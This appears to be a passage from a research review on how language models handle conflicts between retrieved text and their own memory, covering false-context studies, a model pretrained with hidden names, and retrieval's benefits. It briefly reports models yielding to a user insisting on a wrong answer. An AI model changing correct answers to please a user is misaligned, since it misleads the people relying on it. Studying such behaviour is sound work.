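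Newer models also readily follow false text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In a second version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the prompt introduced the false sentence as a new source that disagreed with it. Claude followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. In this version, all five models tested were less likely to follow the false sentence when the subject was more popular, which fits ClashEval's finding about confidence.

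These rates include questions that the models could not answer from memory, so they do not measure how often the models abandoned correct knowledge. The prompt also gave no reason to doubt the sentence, and a user who supplies a text often wants an answer based on it. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

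The wording of the false text also affects whether a model follows it. Jeripity Venkata compares a 2021 study in which models kept to their memory about 47% of the time with a 2024 study in which they followed the text about 96% of the time. The first study swapped a name in an existing passage, which left clues that something was wrong, while the second used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

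Pagadala and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the memory is wrong and the text is right. They gave four open models passages containing the answer. Three were right 93% to 95% of the time even when the conversation contained their own confident wrong answer. The fourth, Nemotron, fell from 73% accuracy without the earlier answer to 57% with it, and to 40% when a user insisted that the wrong answer was correct. Insistence also reduced gpt-oss-120b's accuracy, from 95% to 82%, though the model declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

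An earlier answer in the conversation had more influence when the passages did not contain the correct answer. Google's Gemma 4 declined to answer 383 such questions with no earlier answer in the conversation. When the conversation included a confident statement of its own wrong answer, it repeated that answer on 160 of those 383 questions.

Models can often detect a conflict without resolving it well. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models recognised about 90% of conflicts between documents, but repeating a claim still influenced their answers. Telling a model to abstain may not help either. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), this approach failed for the small models tested when a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one in a passage.

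Some researchers have looked for separate parts of the network that draw on memory and on text. Finding such parts might make it easier to control which source the model uses. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which attention heads switched between these roles when the degree of conflict between memory and text changed slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to control the choice reliably.

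### A model trained to remember less

If a wrong memory can override good text, a model with fewer memories might use text more safely. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tested this by pretraining a model on text in which a program had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things with labels such as PERSON184. A name kept the same label throughout a document, but a label could stand for different names in different documents. Numbers and dates stayed in place, so the model could learn that someone was born on 9 March, but not that the person was Ferrisby. The program missed an estimated 10% to 13% of names.

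When a user asks a question, the program hides the names in the question and in any retrieved text, and restores them in the answer. The researchers trained pairs of models, one with hidden names and one without, at sizes from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned both on each task. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter pair, except in the last two rows, for which the paper does not give the model size.

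| Measure | Ordinary model | Model trained with hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled without text | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Score on Natural Questions with retrieved text | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Score on TriviaQA with retrieved text | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Natural Questions declined | 11% | 19% |
| ECE when answering from text | 0.115 | 0.083 |
| AUROC when answering from text | 0.756 | 0.795 |

When given a search tool, the model trained with hidden names used it on 56% of the questions in Natural Questions, versus 41% for the ordinary model, and gave unsupported answers 13.2% of the time, versus 21.5%. A retriever trained the same way also found relevant passages more often, as we would expect if encoded answers bias a search.

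In return, the model gives up nearly all its recall, so it has little to fall back on when a search fails, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. It also has no memory to check a page against. If the page gives 2 May for Ferrisby's birthday, a model that remembers 9 March has some chance of rejecting the error, but one that never learned the date can only look for signs of error in the text itself. When the researchers added irrelevant or misleading sentences to good text, this model's score fell from 92.0 to 82.6, while the ordinary model's fell from 91.2 to 78.5. The smaller drop shows better resistance to distraction, but the experiment did not test what happens when the only relevant page is wrong.

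It is also unclear whether the gains come from the model remembering less. In other experiments, Cohen and colleagues hid only half the names, or trained an ordinary model further with hidden names.

| Training | Average score without text | Average score with text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.1 | 43.1 |
| Half the names hidden | 20.9 | 44.5 |
| All names hidden | 2.9 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary, then further training with all names hidden | 28.5 | 46.8 |

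The further training produced 3.7 points of the 5-point gain and removed only 5.6 of the 31.2 points of recall. Hiding half the names removed 13.2 points of recall and produced a gain of only 1.4. Practice at taking names from the text may therefore matter more than forgetting them. This comparison is only suggestive, because its scores with text do not match the paper's main results for the same tests. The experiments also used at most 20 billion tokens of training text, and Cohen and colleagues note that the effect may differ for models trained on trillions.

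### How much retrieved text helps

Despite these failures, retrieval prevents many errors. In ClashEval, a correct document cut GPT-4o's error rate from 53% to 6% and raised its accuracy on news questions from 9% to 97%. In *DeclineCraft*, where models had to rely on whatever the retriever returned, retrieval raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%. In 33 of 40 configurations, models both attempted more of the answerable questions and correctly declined more of the unanswerable ones.

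Search helps less when models already know many of the answers. It added about 13 points in the experiments by Xie and colleagues and about 4 in those by Ning and colleagues. The largest gains also came under favourable conditions. ClashEval supplied a document known to contain the answer, and *DeclineCraft* used a single wiki in which the retriever found the right passage for 91% of answerable questions. Neither test used live web search, where pages vary more in quality.

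A search should be especially useful for finding an obscure poet's birthday, because the model is unlikely to remember it. But only one page may give the date, and if that page is wrong, the model is unlikely to catch the error from memory or from a second source.
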